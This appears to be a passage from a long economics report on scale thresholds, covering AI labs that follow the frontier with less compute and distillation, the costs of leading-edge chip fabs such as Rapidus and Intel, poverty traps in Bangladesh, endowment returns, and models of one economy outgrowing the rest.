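| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 500 (speculative) | 147 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 66 (speculative) | 150 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 | 146 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 | 148 |

If these estimates are right, Kimi K2.5 scored within two points of GPT-5 less than six months later, using 9% of the training compute. It slightly outscored Grok 4 with about 1% of the compute, though Grok 4 is an easy comparison because Epoch AI thinks it was probably inefficient for its size. The scores are also uncertain by several points. Even so, a final run with a small fraction of a leader's compute has produced a similar model soon after the leader's.

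Even the followers have large budgets by ordinary standards. Anthropic spent $2.33 billion on compute in the first half of 2025, so a company with a tenth of its budget still had hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Open-weight models also come from large companies such as Alibaba, Google and OpenAI, so some of the evidence that small developers can keep up only shows that large ones sometimes publish their models.

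The French company Mistral AI is a closer test of what a smaller independent developer can do. In September 2025 it raised €1.7 billion, most of it from ASML, a Dutch maker of chipmaking machines. This was one of the largest investments in a European AI company, but it equals about 4% of OpenAI's planned compute spending for 2026. Mistral also has to pay for staff and customer service. It trained Mistral Large 3, an open-weight model released in December 2025, on 3,000 advanced Nvidia chips.

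Mistral has therefore crossed the absolute threshold for building a large general model. The four-month lag behind the frontier may not apply to it, because Chinese developers made the open-weight models that set the most recent lags in the comparisons above. A customer who wants the best open-weight model can choose one of theirs, so Mistral competes with other followers as well as the leaders, though some European customers may prefer a European supplier even if its model is weaker.

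### How followers depend on leaders

Epoch AI considers three ways a developer with a tenth of a rival's compute might keep up: inventing better methods, copying the rival's methods, and training on the output of the rival's model.

Small developers are unlikely to close the gap with richer rivals through invention. A shortage of compute gives them a reason to find efficient techniques, and DeepSeek has invented several. But researchers need compute to test whether an idea works at scale, and richer companies can run more tests. Richer companies also pay more. A junior researcher earns about $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. The companies with the most compute produced several of the most important inventions, including reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

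Copying a method is faster than inventing it. After OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in 2024, several other developers produced their own within months, some with much less compute. Similarly, a small academic team took less than seven months to build a system comparable to AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. The team knew only the general outline of AlphaFold 2's design. Their system scored 80% on the standard test, against 90% for AlphaFold 2.

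Labs also gain knowledge by hiring from rivals, for example when researchers leave OpenAI for Mistral. But the leaders learn from their competitors too, and can read everything the open ones publish. Labs that copy a method also still need to run experiments. Zhipu AI and MiniMax still use much more compute on experiments than on final runs.

Training on a rival's output, loosely called *distillation*, helps followers more. A developer sends a leading model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples from its R1 model to train smaller models. R1 scored 80% on a set of hard mathematics problems. A model with 32 billion parameters that learned from its answers scored 73%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 29%.

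Epoch AI guesses that distillation can cut the compute needed for broadly similar capabilities several-fold, though probably not tenfold. The reduction can be much larger for a narrow skill such as school mathematics. But distillation isn't enough to make a good reasoning model, which also has to learn by trial and error, and that takes a great deal of compute.

How much the leading followers rely on distillation is disputed. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's output. MiniMax allegedly had at least 10 million exchanges with Claude, which might have supplied 100 billion *tokens*, or fragments of words, about 25 times as much text as DeepSeek's examples contained. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, the American government's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, made a similar accusation against Moonshot. The weak cyber results of Moonshot's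 Kimi K3 lend it some support, because a model trained on another's answers could well do better on familiar tests than on unfamiliar, difficult work. But weak results could also come from a lack of compute or of suitable training.

The lag is therefore short partly because the leaders sell access to their models and can't keep their methods secret. If a leader reserved its best model for itself or a few customers, followers would have nothing to distil, though they might still learn that a capability was possible and hear rumours of how it worked. The lag would then probably lengthen towards the figure the formula gives.

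This dependence also limits what the followers show about copying a larger rival's strategy on a smaller scale. OpenAI's strategy is to spend heavily on finding out what works and release the results first. Instead of doing the same on a smaller budget, Moonshot has found a cheaper way to get similar results, which works only while other developers pay to find the methods it copies.

### Does a short lag matter?

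On one reading, a follower soon gains the capabilities that matter to customers. Epoch AI estimates that models that run on a personal computer match the frontier within a year, and concludes that a company would struggle to keep its market advantage without improving its models. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the programming tasks that took Anthropic's revenue above $65 billion a year. A hospital that uses AI to summarise patients' notes gets the same benefit from a given model whether or not a better one exists.

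On the other reading, last year's model doesn't compete with this year's. A company can have everything the leader had a year ago and still lose its customers, staff and investors to the leader. The leader can also use its newest model to speed up its research.

Anthropic's accounts support the second reading. In the first half of 2025, the company kept 12% of its revenue after paying to serve customers. A year later it kept 85%, although open-weight models only months behind were available at much lower prices. Customers were evidently willing to pay a large premium for a model a few months ahead. Part of the premium may reflect scarcity, since Anthropic says customers wanted more computing power than it had.

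But a high margin on sales doesn't mean the frontier strategy pays well overall. After research costs, Anthropic still made an operating loss in the first half of 2026. Sutton's model predicts something like this, because firms keep raising their sunk spending until it absorbs the profits from their lead. If the frontier pays only a normal return, a group that can't afford it might do just as well by investing elsewhere. The large strategy would still yield more influence per unit of resources if investors are right to expect much larger returns later.

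How much a lag matters also depends on what a group wants to do. In computer security, an attacker may need only a model that is good enough. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 could exploit flaws in the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each, using fixes that the developers had published but not yet sent to users. The attacker has to act before users receive the update, but the existence of a better model doesn't prevent the attack.

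A defender with a better model can find and fix flaws before attackers know about them. AISI therefore treats the lag as time for defenders to prepare. According to its mid-2026 figures, defenders have four to seven months to use the leading closed models before attackers can get similar capabilities in a model without effective safeguards.

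## Chip fabrication plants

The chips behind frontier models come from a small number of plants, which are among the most expensive factories ever built. A plant prints layers of circuit patterns on a *wafer*, a thin disc of silicon usually 300 millimetres across, and then cuts the wafer into chips. Engineers call a complete method for making chips this way a *process*. Each new generation of process fits more transistors into the same area, and the newest is called the *leading edge*. Names such as 7 nm and 2 nm, or Intel's 18A and 14A, now label generations and don't measure anything on the chip.

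A company that wants a small leading-edge plant has trouble shrinking the individual machines, the production line and the cost of developing the process.

### The price of one machine

Lithography machines use light to project circuit patterns onto the wafer. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only ASML sells machines that produce it. ASML (2025) lists how many machines of each type it sold in 2025 and for how much, which gives these average prices:

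| Type of machine | Sold in 2025 | Average price |
|---|---|---|
| High-NA EUV, for the finest patterns | 4 | €289 million |
| Standard EUV | 44 | €237 million |
| Immersion, the most precise type without EUV | 131 | €79 million |
| ArF dry | 16 | €27 million |
| KrF | 78 | €13 million |
| I-line, the oldest type | 54 | €6 million |

A plant that makes ten wafers a month pays as much for an EUV machine as one that makes thousands. The average standard EUV machine cost €172 million in 2023 and 38% more two years later. The speed of the model that most customers bought also rose by 38%, from 160 wafers an hour to 220, according to Equibles' *Earnings Call Transcript*. A busy plant therefore pays about the same as before for each layer it prints, but a plant that couldn't keep the old machine busy pays €65 million more for speed it can't use.

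### A line that has to balance

Wafers also pass through machines that deposit materials, etch them away, clean the surface and check the result. The sequence has hundreds of steps and takes months. As in the bottling example, the machines' capacities have to match.

Suppose one EUV machine can do its share of the work on 8,000 wafers a month, one immersion machine on 6,000 and one KrF machine on 12,000. The capacities are only illustrative, though an EUV machine would handle about 8,000 wafers a month if it ran non-stop at 220 an hour and each wafer needed 20 EUV layers. At ASML's average prices, the plant's lithography machines would cost:

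| Wafers a month | EUV, immersion and KrF machines | Total cost | Cost per wafer of monthly capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,200 | 1, 1 and 1 | €329 million | €274,000 |
| 6,000 | 1, 1 and 1 | €329 million | €55,000 |
| 9,000 | 2, 2 and 1 | €645 million | €72,000 |
| 24,000 | 3, 4 and 2 | €1,053 million | €44,000 |

The plant that makes 24,000 wafers a month keeps every machine busy. A plant that makes 6,000 pays only 25% more per wafer, but one that makes 1,200 pays six times as much. The plant that makes 9,000 pays more per wafer than the one that makes 6,000, because its output just exceeds the capacity of two of its machines and it has to buy a second of each.

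A real plant has many more kinds of machine, so it is harder to match their capacities exactly. It also needs spare capacity, since a plant with one EUV machine can't finish any wafers while that machine is broken.

### Paying for a process once

Before a plant can sell anything, engineers spend years finding a sequence of steps that reliably produces working chips. This work is a fixed cost, almost all of it sunk. It continues after production starts, as engineers raise the *yield*, or the share of chips that work. Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, said in November 2026 that yields on 18A had reached about 70%, up from "horrible" figures when he took over in March 2025, according to ABC Money's *Intel Lands First External Customer for Its 18A Chips* (2026). A plant that processes few wafers has fewer chances to find the causes of defects.

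Published figures rarely give both the cost of a leading-edge project and its planned output. Rapidus, founded in 2022 to make 2 nm chips in Japan, is an exception. It needs about ¥4 trillion ($25 billion) to reach roughly 25,000 wafers a month, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rapidus secures $1.7 billion from Japan’s government and private investors*.

Suppose that $10 billion of this pays for developing the process and $15 billion for the plant, and that the company has to recover both within five years. Suppose also that materials, power and labour cost another $4,000 per wafer. The example ignores interest.

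| Wafers a month | Cost per wafer in the full-size plant | Cost per wafer if the plant shrinks in proportion |
|---|---|---|
| 25,000 | $20,700 | $20,700 |
| 12,500 | $37,300 | $27,300 |
| 1,250 | $337,300 | $147,300 |

At full volume, the company makes 1.5 million wafers in five years, and each wafer costs $6,700 in development and $10,000 in plant. At a twentieth of the volume, development alone costs $133,000 per wafer. The middle column shows a company that builds the whole plant and can't find enough customers. The last column shows a company that deliberately builds a small plant, but it understates the cost per wafer because the machines can't be scaled down in proportion to output.

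At $30,000 per wafer, the full-size plant has to sell about 16,000 wafers a month to break even. A company that could shrink its plant freely would still need to sell about 10,400 a month, because it would still have to pay for the process.

A company with several plants can use the same process in all of them. With four plants like the one in the example, development costs $1,700 per wafer instead of $6,700, and the total cost per wafer falls by 24%. The minimum efficient scale for a leading-edge company is therefore larger than for a single plant. In the industries Bain studied in the 1950s, owning several plants saved at most 4%.

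### Fewer firms in each generation

More than 20 companies made chips with 130 nm processes, which reached volume production around 2001. Six eventually had a 16 nm or 14 nm process: Intel, Samsung, GlobalFoundries, the Taiwanese companies TSMC and UMC, and China's SMIC. UMC and GlobalFoundries stopped there, leaving four companies at 7 nm. Only TSMC, Samsung and Intel make chips at the 2 nm generation. *Intel 2025 Q2 Financials* (Smith and Cutress, 2025) described Intel as one of three remaining leading-edge makers.

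World chip sales grew from about $140 billion in 2001 to more than $600 billion in 2024. The cost of entry rose with the market, as in Sutton's model.

Scale doesn't fully explain the decline in numbers. Export controls prevent SMIC from buying EUV machines. AMD, an American chip company, moved its plants into a new company, GlobalFoundries, in 2009 because it preferred to design chips and let others make them. The decisions of companies near the threshold are more direct evidence of where it lies.

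### GlobalFoundries stops at 7 nm

In August 2018, GlobalFoundries stopped work on its 7 nm process indefinitely, although it had done most of the development and planned to start production within about a year. It was one of the largest *foundries*, companies that make chips other companies have designed, but its yearly revenue of about $6 billion was less than a fifth of TSMC's.

By then, GlobalFoundries' development spending was sunk, so it only had to decide whether further investment in production capacity and later generations would pay for itself. It concluded that too few of its customers would move to 7 nm.

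AMD, GlobalFoundries' most important customer for advanced chips, took its 7 nm orders to TSMC. GlobalFoundries, which had been too small to compete at the leading edge, concentrated on improving its older processes and made a profit of about $1.4 billion in 2022.

### Intel makes 14A conditional

Intel is a harder case because it is much larger. It had about $53 billion in revenue in 2024 and planned $18 billion of capital spending for 2025. It also designs its own processors, so it begins each generation with a large in-house customer.

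In July 2025, Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, said that sales of Intel's own products had been enough to justify investment in every process up to 18A. The next one, 14A, would cost so much more that it needed "both Intel products and a meaningful external customer" to earn an acceptable return, as quoted in Futurum's *Intel Q2 FY 2025 Results Beat on Revenue* (2025). Intel warned in its quarterly filing that without such a customer it might pause or discontinue 14A and later processes. It also said in the filing that it had been "unsuccessful to date" in winning any significant foundry customer, according to CRN's *Intel’s Earnings Bombshell*.

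If Tan was right, the threshold rose from below Intel's size to above it in a single generation. But he had reason to exaggerate. Intel is the only American company that makes leading-edge chips, and the warning put pressure on customers and the American government to support Intel. A month later, the government took a 10% stake in the company, and Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, then invested $5 billion.

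On 18 November 2026, Tan announced that Intel had signed its first external customer for 18A. He didn't name the customer or say how much it would buy. Mint's *Intel lands first 18A chip customer, takes on TSMC* reports that the customer chose 18A-P, a refined version of 18A. ABC Money doubts that the customer is new since, according to reports in October 2025, Intel was already making an AI chip for Microsoft on 18A or 18A-P.

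Intel's condition was about 14A, so the deal doesn't meet it, but Intel has carried on with 14A anyway. AktienCheck's *Intel Aktie* gives 2027 as the target for the first 14A product and 2028 for volume production. Intel may be able to justify 14A with fewer outside orders than Tan implied, or it may be investing in the hope that customers will come, with more confidence now that the government is a shareholder. The evidence from Intel is therefore weaker than that from GlobalFoundries, which gave up a process it had nearly finished.

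### Rapidus

Rapidus is trying to enter leading-edge chipmaking with one plant in Hokkaido, Japan. IBM transferred the main elements of its 2 nm technology to Rapidus, which therefore didn't have to invent a process from scratch. The two companies are now adapting that technology for volume production, according to Jacobs (2026) in *Japan's Rapidus ramps up 2nm chip plans*. Rapidus opened a pilot line in April 2025 and demonstrated working 2 nm transistors that July.

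Even with IBM's help for Rapidus, Japan's support for the company's research and development alone has reached $15 billion. That total covers equipment as well as process development. Some development spending is unavoidable because engineers have to make a process work on their own machines.

Very little of the ¥4 trillion Rapidus needs comes from private investors. In February 2026, 32 companies, including Toyota and Sony, invested a combined ¥167.6 billion, about 4% of the total. The government expects its support to exceed ¥3 trillion by the end of fiscal 2027, according to Tech Times' *Rapidus Gets ¥150B as Japan Shifts From Chip Subsidies to Direct Ownership* (2026). In return, the government can veto major decisions, and it can convert its non-voting shares into majority control if the company gets into financial trouble.

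If McAfee and Mialon are right that most firms can fund profitable entry, the small private contribution suggests that investors don't expect an ordinary profit from Rapidus. The Japanese government may still think the project worthwhile, because it wants a domestic supply of advanced chips in case a conflict over Taiwan interrupts imports.

Rapidus's main difficulty is finding customers. It said in February that it was talking to more than 60 potential customers, but by July it had no firm commitment from any of them to buy in volume (James, 2026, *Rapidus fab roadmap examined*). In October it announced partnerships with 17 companies that will help customers design chips for its process. It plans to start production in the second half of the fiscal year that begins in April 2027.

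Khaleej Times' *Japan's $15 billion Rapidus chip bet hinges on winning customers* (2026) quotes an executive who is wary of moving orders from TSMC to Rapidus because his company couldn't go back if the move failed. An analyst in the same article thinks plenty of customers have orders too small to get much attention from TSMC. Rapidus hopes to attract them by processing wafers one at a time instead of in batches, which should shorten the wait for finished chips but may cost too much at high volume.

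Rapidus needs a much larger budget relative to its output than TSMC does. Its planned output of 300,000 wafers a year is less than 2% of TSMC's 2024 capacity of about 17 million, but its $25 billion budget equals about seven months of TSMC's capital spending in 2025. This comparison overstates Rapidus's disadvantage, because much of TSMC's capacity uses older, cheaper processes in plants it paid for long ago. Still, Rapidus has had to buy the same kinds of machine as TSMC and develop a complete process for a single plant.

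Its progress shows that a newcomer can reach at least the pilot stage if a rich country pays. The ¥4 trillion that Japan is spending over several years is less than 1% of its national income for one year, but the company may never cover its costs.

### A factory for half-inch wafers

Japan's National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST) instead made everything smaller, including the wafer. AIST's *Minimal Fab* describes a plant that processes wafers 12.5 millimetres (about half an inch) across, one at a time. Each machine is about 30 centimetres wide and takes about a minute per wafer. The machines keep the wafer clean inside a sealed system, so the plant doesn't need an expensive cleanroom.

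Hara, Khumpuang and colleagues (2016) describe a plant intended to need only a thousandth of the usual investment. In 2020, SemiMedia reported a starting price of $5.8 million for such a plant, compared with up to $10 billion for a TSMC plant that can make more than 100,000 wafers a month.

The Minimal Fab comes close to proportional copying when output is measured by silicon area. At one wafer a minute, it could process about 43,000 small wafers a month. A standard wafer has 576 times the area of a small one, so this is equivalent to 75 standard wafers, or about 1/1,300 of the TSMC plant's output. Its starting price is about 1/1,700 of the TSMC plant's cost. The comparison assumes that the line runs day and night and that no step causes a delay, but it suggests that AIST made the machines and the line divisible.

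The small-volume system differs from a large plant in how complex a chip it can make. In 2018, AIST had a process ready for the system, and the Japanese space agency, JAXA, used it to make a chip with about 1,000 transistors. JAXA's *Succeeded in Prototyping Integrated Circuits (ICs) with a Small-Volume Production System* (2019) reports that the chip worked and that one of the agency's circuit engineers operated the machines himself. Intel's first microprocessor, the 4004 of 1971, had 2,300 transistors. A leading phone processor now has about 20 billion.

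Frost & Sullivan, a consultancy, says the system can make features as small as 800 nanometres, a size ordinary plants had reached 30 years earlier. Nanoindustry describes plans for an electron-beam machine that could draw features of 100 nanometres. That would be a large improvement but still far behind the most advanced plants, and such machines are slow because they draw each pattern with a beam instead of projecting it all at once.

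The small wafer also limits chip size. The largest square that fits on it has an area of 78 square millimetres, while Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, measures 814. Even a plant that matched TSMC's process could not make an H100 on such a wafer.

The Minimal Fab can be better than a large plant for some purposes. A company can use it to test a new sensor without waiting months for an ordinary plant, or to make a few hundred special chips for a spacecraft. AIST has used it to make simple circuits and tiny moving parts. The Minimal Fab copies a leading plant's way of turning money into silicon area, but it can't make the chips that give TSMC its influence.

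### What older processes can do

GlobalFoundries could stop at 12 nm because most products don't need a leading-edge chip. Cars, washing machines and power supplies use chips that are cheaper to make on older processes. Even Intel is developing a 12 nm process with UMC for foundry customers.

ASML's sales give some idea of how much older equipment the industry still buys. According to ASML's *Financial performance*, it sold 279 lithography machines without EUV in 2025 and 48 with it. Not all of the 279 went to plants with older processes, because leading-edge plants also need the older types for their less delicate layers. The 48 EUV machines brought in nearly half of the revenue.

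Control of older chips can give a country or company considerable influence. In October 2025, after the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, which makes very simple chips for cars, China blocked exports from a factory owned by the company. Some carmakers soon had to cut production. A small supplier can have this influence if customers can't replace its product quickly, though they will usually look for another supplier afterwards.

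Older processes are a poorer substitute in AI. Huawei, which can't buy TSMC's latest chips, connects hundreds of less advanced chips made in China to compete with Nvidia systems that use fewer chips. Huawei's systems provide a lot of computing power but use much more electricity. A country with cheap power might accept the extra expense, but a company that pays for its own electricity would struggle to match its rivals' prices.

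Plants for older processes also require a large minimum investment. TSMC and three European partners are building a plant in Dresden for processes from 28 nm to 12 nm. It will cost more than €10 billion and make 40,000 wafers a month, or about €250,000 per wafer of monthly capacity. Rapidus needs about $1 million per wafer of monthly capacity, including process development. The Dresden plant is much better value for a buyer who can use its chips, but the German government still had to provide €5 billion of the cost.

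## What happens over time to groups below a threshold

When GlobalFoundries gave up its 7 nm process, it lost the profits it might have made from that generation of chips and the chance to invest those profits in the next. A group that misses a large project may suffer a single loss, or its share may keep shrinking every year.

Suppose a group holds 1% of the world's resources and can't afford a project that everyone else carries out. If the project makes the others 10% richer and everyone then grows at the same rate, the group's share falls to 0.91% and stays there. If the project instead raises the others' growth to 7% a year while the group grows at 4%, the group's share after t years is

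1.04ᵗ / (1.04ᵗ + 99 × 1.07ᵗ)

| Effect of missing the project | Share after 25 years | After 50 years | After 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Others gain 10% once | 0.91% | 0.91% | 0.91% |
| Group grows at 6%, others at 7% | 0.79% | 0.63% | 0.39% |
| Group grows at 4%, others at 7% | 0.49% | 0.24% | 0.06% |

With a growth gap of three percentage points a year, the group loses about half its share in 25 years, even though it ends up 2.7 times as rich as at the start. A lasting difference in growth therefore matters more than almost any single project. The question is whether small holders grow more slowly because they are small.

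### Cows and carts in Bangladesh

A poor household in rural Bangladesh can earn more by keeping a cow than by working in other people's fields, but it can't buy half a cow. In 2007, the development organisation BRAC began giving very poor women a productive asset of their choice, along with training and temporary support. Balboni, Bandiera and colleagues (2022), in *Why Do People Stay Poor?*, followed the recipients over the next 11 years.

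The assets were worth about 9,045 taka, or $490 after adjusting for local prices, and 91% of the women chose a cow. The researchers randomly selected 20 areas to receive the programme in 2007 and 20 to receive it later. Their main results cover about 3,300 households in the first group. Most of these households owned almost nothing beforehand, though some had a cart or a shed.

Balboni and colleagues estimated a threshold of 9,309 taka ($504), including the value of the transfer. About two-thirds of the households ended up above it. Over the next four years, the assets of households above the threshold grew by 16% on average, while the assets of those below it shrank by 14%.

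The typical transfer fell short of the threshold by about 300 taka ($16), roughly the price of a cart or a livestock shed. A woman with a cart can take milk to a distant market that pays better, and she can't rent one for just one day a week. Suppose a woman's assets are worth $500 and lose 10% of their value, or $50, a year through wear, illness and age. If she can save $80 a year with a cart but only $20 without one, her assets grow by $30 a year with the cart and shrink by $30 without it.

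This is an example of a *poverty trap*, in which being poor causes people to stay poor. In the paper's model, a household with assets K this year has

sAf(K) + (1 − δ)K

next year, where Af(K) is what it earns, s is the fraction it saves and δ is the rate at which assets wear out. There is a trap if this is less than K just below some threshold and more than K just above it. Someone who starts slightly below the threshold then slides back, even if she is as able and as thrifty as her neighbour.

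By 2018, the gap in assets between households above and below the threshold had widened by about $542, more than the value of the original transfer. Those above it had bought more cows and land. They consumed less than the others in the early years, apparently because they were reinvesting, but more by 2018. Crossing the threshold did not guarantee success, though. Among the younger women who started above it, almost half still had at least the value of the transfer in 2018, compared with 30% of those who started below it.

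The study's main weakness is that the researchers randomly assigned cows but not carts. Women who already owned a cart may have been better at business. In areas that had not yet received the programme, households with slightly more assets did not pull ahead, so cart owners were not already getting richer. But that comparison can't show how well they would have done with a cow.

Balboni and colleagues therefore compared households that had the same assets but probably faced different thresholds, for example because cows brought in more money in some villages than in others. Households above their own threshold still gained and those below it lost. This makes talent a less likely explanation, though a trial with randomly assigned carts would be more convincing.

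Before the programme, 97% of the working women in the poorest households did only wage labour. According to the study's model, 90% would have specialised in livestock if they had owned as much as their richer neighbours. The estimated gain from this larger strategy is $15 million a year, compared with a one-time cost of $1 million to lift all the modelled households to the threshold.

### How common are such traps?

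Earlier studies mostly did not find poverty traps. *Do Poverty Traps Exist?* (Kraay and McKenzie, 2014) reviewed household studies that found none in China, Hungary, Russia, Pakistan, Ethiopia and Mexico. Other studies found signs of traps in South Africa and in remote parts of Kenya and Madagascar. The paper concluded that traps are rare and mostly limited to remote or otherwise disadvantaged places.

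Ordinary surveys may miss a trap because few households are near the threshold at any one time. In the Bangladeshi areas still waiting for the programme, only about 6% of households gained as much as the transfer provided. This is a reason to distrust some findings of no trap, but it isn't evidence that traps exist in those places.

*Poverty Traps*, a more recent review by Bandiera, Burgess and colleagues, argues that personal traits, bad luck and traps probably coexist. Three of its four authors also worked on the Bangladesh study. The review describes data from five large countries where many households fall into poverty and climb out again. Much of the decline in poverty there came from people becoming more productive in the work they already did, which doesn't always require a large purchase.

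The Bangladeshi households had almost no savings and could neither borrow enough for a cow nor rent a cart. Indivisibility does the most harm under these conditions. A group with a few million dollars and a bank account has far more ways to invest its money.

### University endowments

American universities invest their endowments in the same financial markets, but the largest endowments are thousands of times the size of the smallest. David Swensen, who ran Yale's investments from 1985 to 2021, moved much of its endowment from ordinary shares and bonds into private companies, hedge funds and other assets that are hard to buy and sell. Many universities copied this approach, known as the *Yale model*.

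The economist Thomas Piketty compared endowments by size in *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2014). These are average yearly returns from 1980 to 2010, after inflation and management costs:

| Size of endowment | Return |
|---|---|
| Harvard, Yale and Princeton | 10.2% |
| More than $1 billion | 8.8% |
| $500 million to $1 billion | 7.8% |
| $100 million to $500 million | 7.1% |
| Less than $100 million | 6.2% |

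Without gifts or spending, a dollar would have grown over 30 years to about $18 at the highest of these returns and $6 at the lowest. A small endowment's size relative to Harvard's would have fallen by two-thirds.

Piketty argued that large endowments earn higher returns because they can afford better advice. Harvard spent nearly $100 million a year on managing about $30 billion, or 0.3%. The same team would cost a $1 billion endowment 10% a year. Even a cheaper team has a threshold. If specialists cost $10 million a year and raise returns by two percentage points before their own pay, an endowment needs $500 million to break even.

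Private funds also set minimum investments. Suppose each fund requires at least $5 million. A university with $1 billion that wants a fifth of its money in such funds can spread $200 million over as many as 40 of them. A university with $20 million that wants the same share has only $4 million to invest, so it can't join any.

A small endowment can, however, buy an *index fund*, which holds a little of every share in a market and charges very low fees. Brad Barber and Guojun Wang found that from 1991 to 2011 the average endowment did no better than a simple mix of stock and bond indexes. Elite universities did better, mainly because they held more alternative assets. Richard Ennis, an investment consultant, found that endowments trailed comparable index portfolios by 1.6 percentage points a year in the decade to June 2018.

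The advantage of size has also reversed in some recent years. In the year to June 2024, endowments under $50 million earned 13.0% and those over $5 billion earned 9.1%, according to the annual study by NACUBO, an association of university finance officers. Public shares did very well that year, and large endowments held proportionally fewer of them. Over the previous ten years, the largest endowments still earned more on average.

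Swensen advised ordinary investors to buy index funds rather than imitate Yale. His results suggest that a large investor with unusual skill and an early start can earn more, but most of his imitators paid high fees for returns they could have had more cheaply. Before 2010, a few endowments using the large strategy did better than any small group could at its own size, but the evidence for that advantage has weakened since. An index fund comes close to proportional copying, because $1,000 in it earns almost the same percentage as $1 billion.

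### Countries that started poor

If poor countries were caught in traps, their incomes should have stagnated. Kraay and McKenzie list a few whose incomes did. Burundi's income per person was $347 in 1960 and $396 in 2010, and those of Haiti and Nicaragua fell slightly. But most poor countries grew:

| Countries, by income per person in 1960 | Average yearly growth per person, 1960–2010 |
|---|---|
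| Poorest fifth | 2.2% |
| Second fifth | 0.9% |
| Third fifth | 2.0% |
| Fourth fifth | 2.4% |
| Richest fifth | 2.1% |

A country that grows this way will pass any absolute threshold that isn't too high. At 2.2% a year, the median country in the poorest fifth would need only 45 years to reach the 1960 income of the richest country in the second fifth, which was about 2.7 times its own.

However, a country can grow and still fall behind. If it grows at 0.9% a year for 50 years while the richest countries grow at 2.1%, its income relative to theirs falls by 45%. This happened on average to the second-poorest fifth of countries but not to the poorest fifth, so starting poor doesn't explain it. The figures also weight every country equally and measure income per person, so India counts as poor even though its economy was large enough to pay for nuclear weapons and a space programme.

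### Growth that speeds up

These averages come from a period in which rich countries grew at a fairly steady rate. Two countries that grow at the same steady rate keep the same relative size, however unequal they are. In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), published by Forethought, Tom Davidson considers what would happen if growth accelerated. Once AI and robots can do all human work, a country can use its output to build more of them, which produce more output. He argues that this feedback would make growth faster and faster, though he notes that most economists don't expect a large acceleration.

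He illustrates this with an equation in which a country's growth rate is proportional to its output. If output starts at Y₀, then after t years it is

Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t)

where k sets the pace. Suppose one country has 60% of world output and grows at 3% a year, and the rest of the world has 40% and grows at 2%.

| Years | Growth of the larger economy | Growth of the smaller | Share of the larger |
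|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 2% | 60% |
| 10 | 4.3% | 2.5% | 63% |
| 20 | 7.5% | 3.3% | 69% |
| 30 | 30% | 5% | 86% |
| 33 | 300% | 5.9% | 98% |

The smaller economy follows the same equation as the larger one, and neither misses a project or makes a mistake, but the smaller one still becomes irrelevant, mostly in the last few years. A few months later the equation gives the larger economy infinite output, so growth has to slow at some point, and the leader's final share depends on when it does. Davidson thinks machines and factories could eventually double in weeks, which would leave plenty of time for the gap to open.

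Trade makes it harder for a leader to pull away. If the other countries trade freely with one another, they grow like one large economy. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so the other countries could outgrow it by combining. A country or bloc needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow the rest. Davidson thinks the United States could reach that share if it led in AI, because Britain's share rose greatly during the industrial revolution. The United States and its allies already produce more than half.

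A leader with more than half of world output would find it expensive to cut off trade, because no country makes everything it needs. The supply chain for advanced chips, for example, runs through many countries. But if cutting off trade reduced every country's output to a third of its previous level, the leader would keep its share. If its economy doubled every year, it would soon recover the loss.

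Davidson takes the objection that technology spreads more seriously. The leader has to discover each new method, while followers can copy it, as Japan and China did in the twentieth century and as followers in AI do now. Even selling AI services abroad would spread the benefits. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so American AI companies would earn the most by helping, say, a German factory build robots. Those robots would be in Germany and could build more there.

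To prevent this, a government would have to stop its own companies from making very profitable sales and keep out spies and hackers. Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest, but only with a large, coordinated effort to stop technology from spreading. He thinks such an effort is most likely to come from a bloc of allies that extends today's export controls on chips, and he is unsure whether it would work.

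Members of the winning bloc might not be safe either. If 100 people have equal resources, 51 of them can combine and outgrow the other 49. Then 26 of the 51 can do the same to the remaining 25. A small group has reason to fear this and might refuse to join the first bloc. Davidson replies that a shared ideology or binding commitments could hold a bloc together, and that a national government could stop part of its economy from breaking away.

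A lead could also become permanent if the leader used it to claim resources that nobody yet owns. For example, less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the earth. A country with 90% of world output for a decade might claim most of the rest, leaving little for a follower that matched its technology after twenty years.

### When rivals converge

Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, published by the research organisation RAND, models the contest between a lead that feeds on itself and technology that spreads. The model has a leading bloc and a following one. Let x be the gap between them in the quality of their AI and z the gap in how widely they use it, both measured in logarithms. If chips are plentiful and any initial head start has ended, the gaps change each year at the rates

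dx/dt = βz − ax

dz/dt = ρx − bz

Here a and b are the rates at which the gaps would close on their own as the follower imitates the leader. Wider use improves the leader's AI through experience, with strength β, and better AI leads to wider use, with strength ρ.

A quality gap of 1 can sustain a gap in use of ρ/b, which in turn can sustain a quality gap of βρ/ab. If a and b are positive, the lead shrinks when βρ/ab is less than 1 and grows when it is more than 1. Suppose each gap would close at 20% a year on its own, so a and b are both 0.2, and β is 0.3. If ρ is 0.1, the ratio is 0.75 and the follower catches up. If ρ is 0.2, the ratio is 1.5 and both gaps eventually grow by about 4.5% a year. A small change in how fast knowledge spreads can therefore reverse the outcome.

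The leader can also pull away if *a* is negative, meaning that better AI speeds up AI research by more than imitation helps the follower. In that case, the blocs diverge whatever the other parameter values are. A shortage of chips slows the leader at first, but it can use its higher income to buy more of them, which is another way a lead can be self-reinforcing.

Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with values drawn at random from wide ranges, giving the leader a head start of three months to two years. The blocs converged in about 21% of the runs. In about half, the leader's income reached at least 100 times the follower's within 20 years. AI progress was self-reinforcing in 96% of these cases. A longer head start made the gap larger but hardly changed how often the blocs converged.

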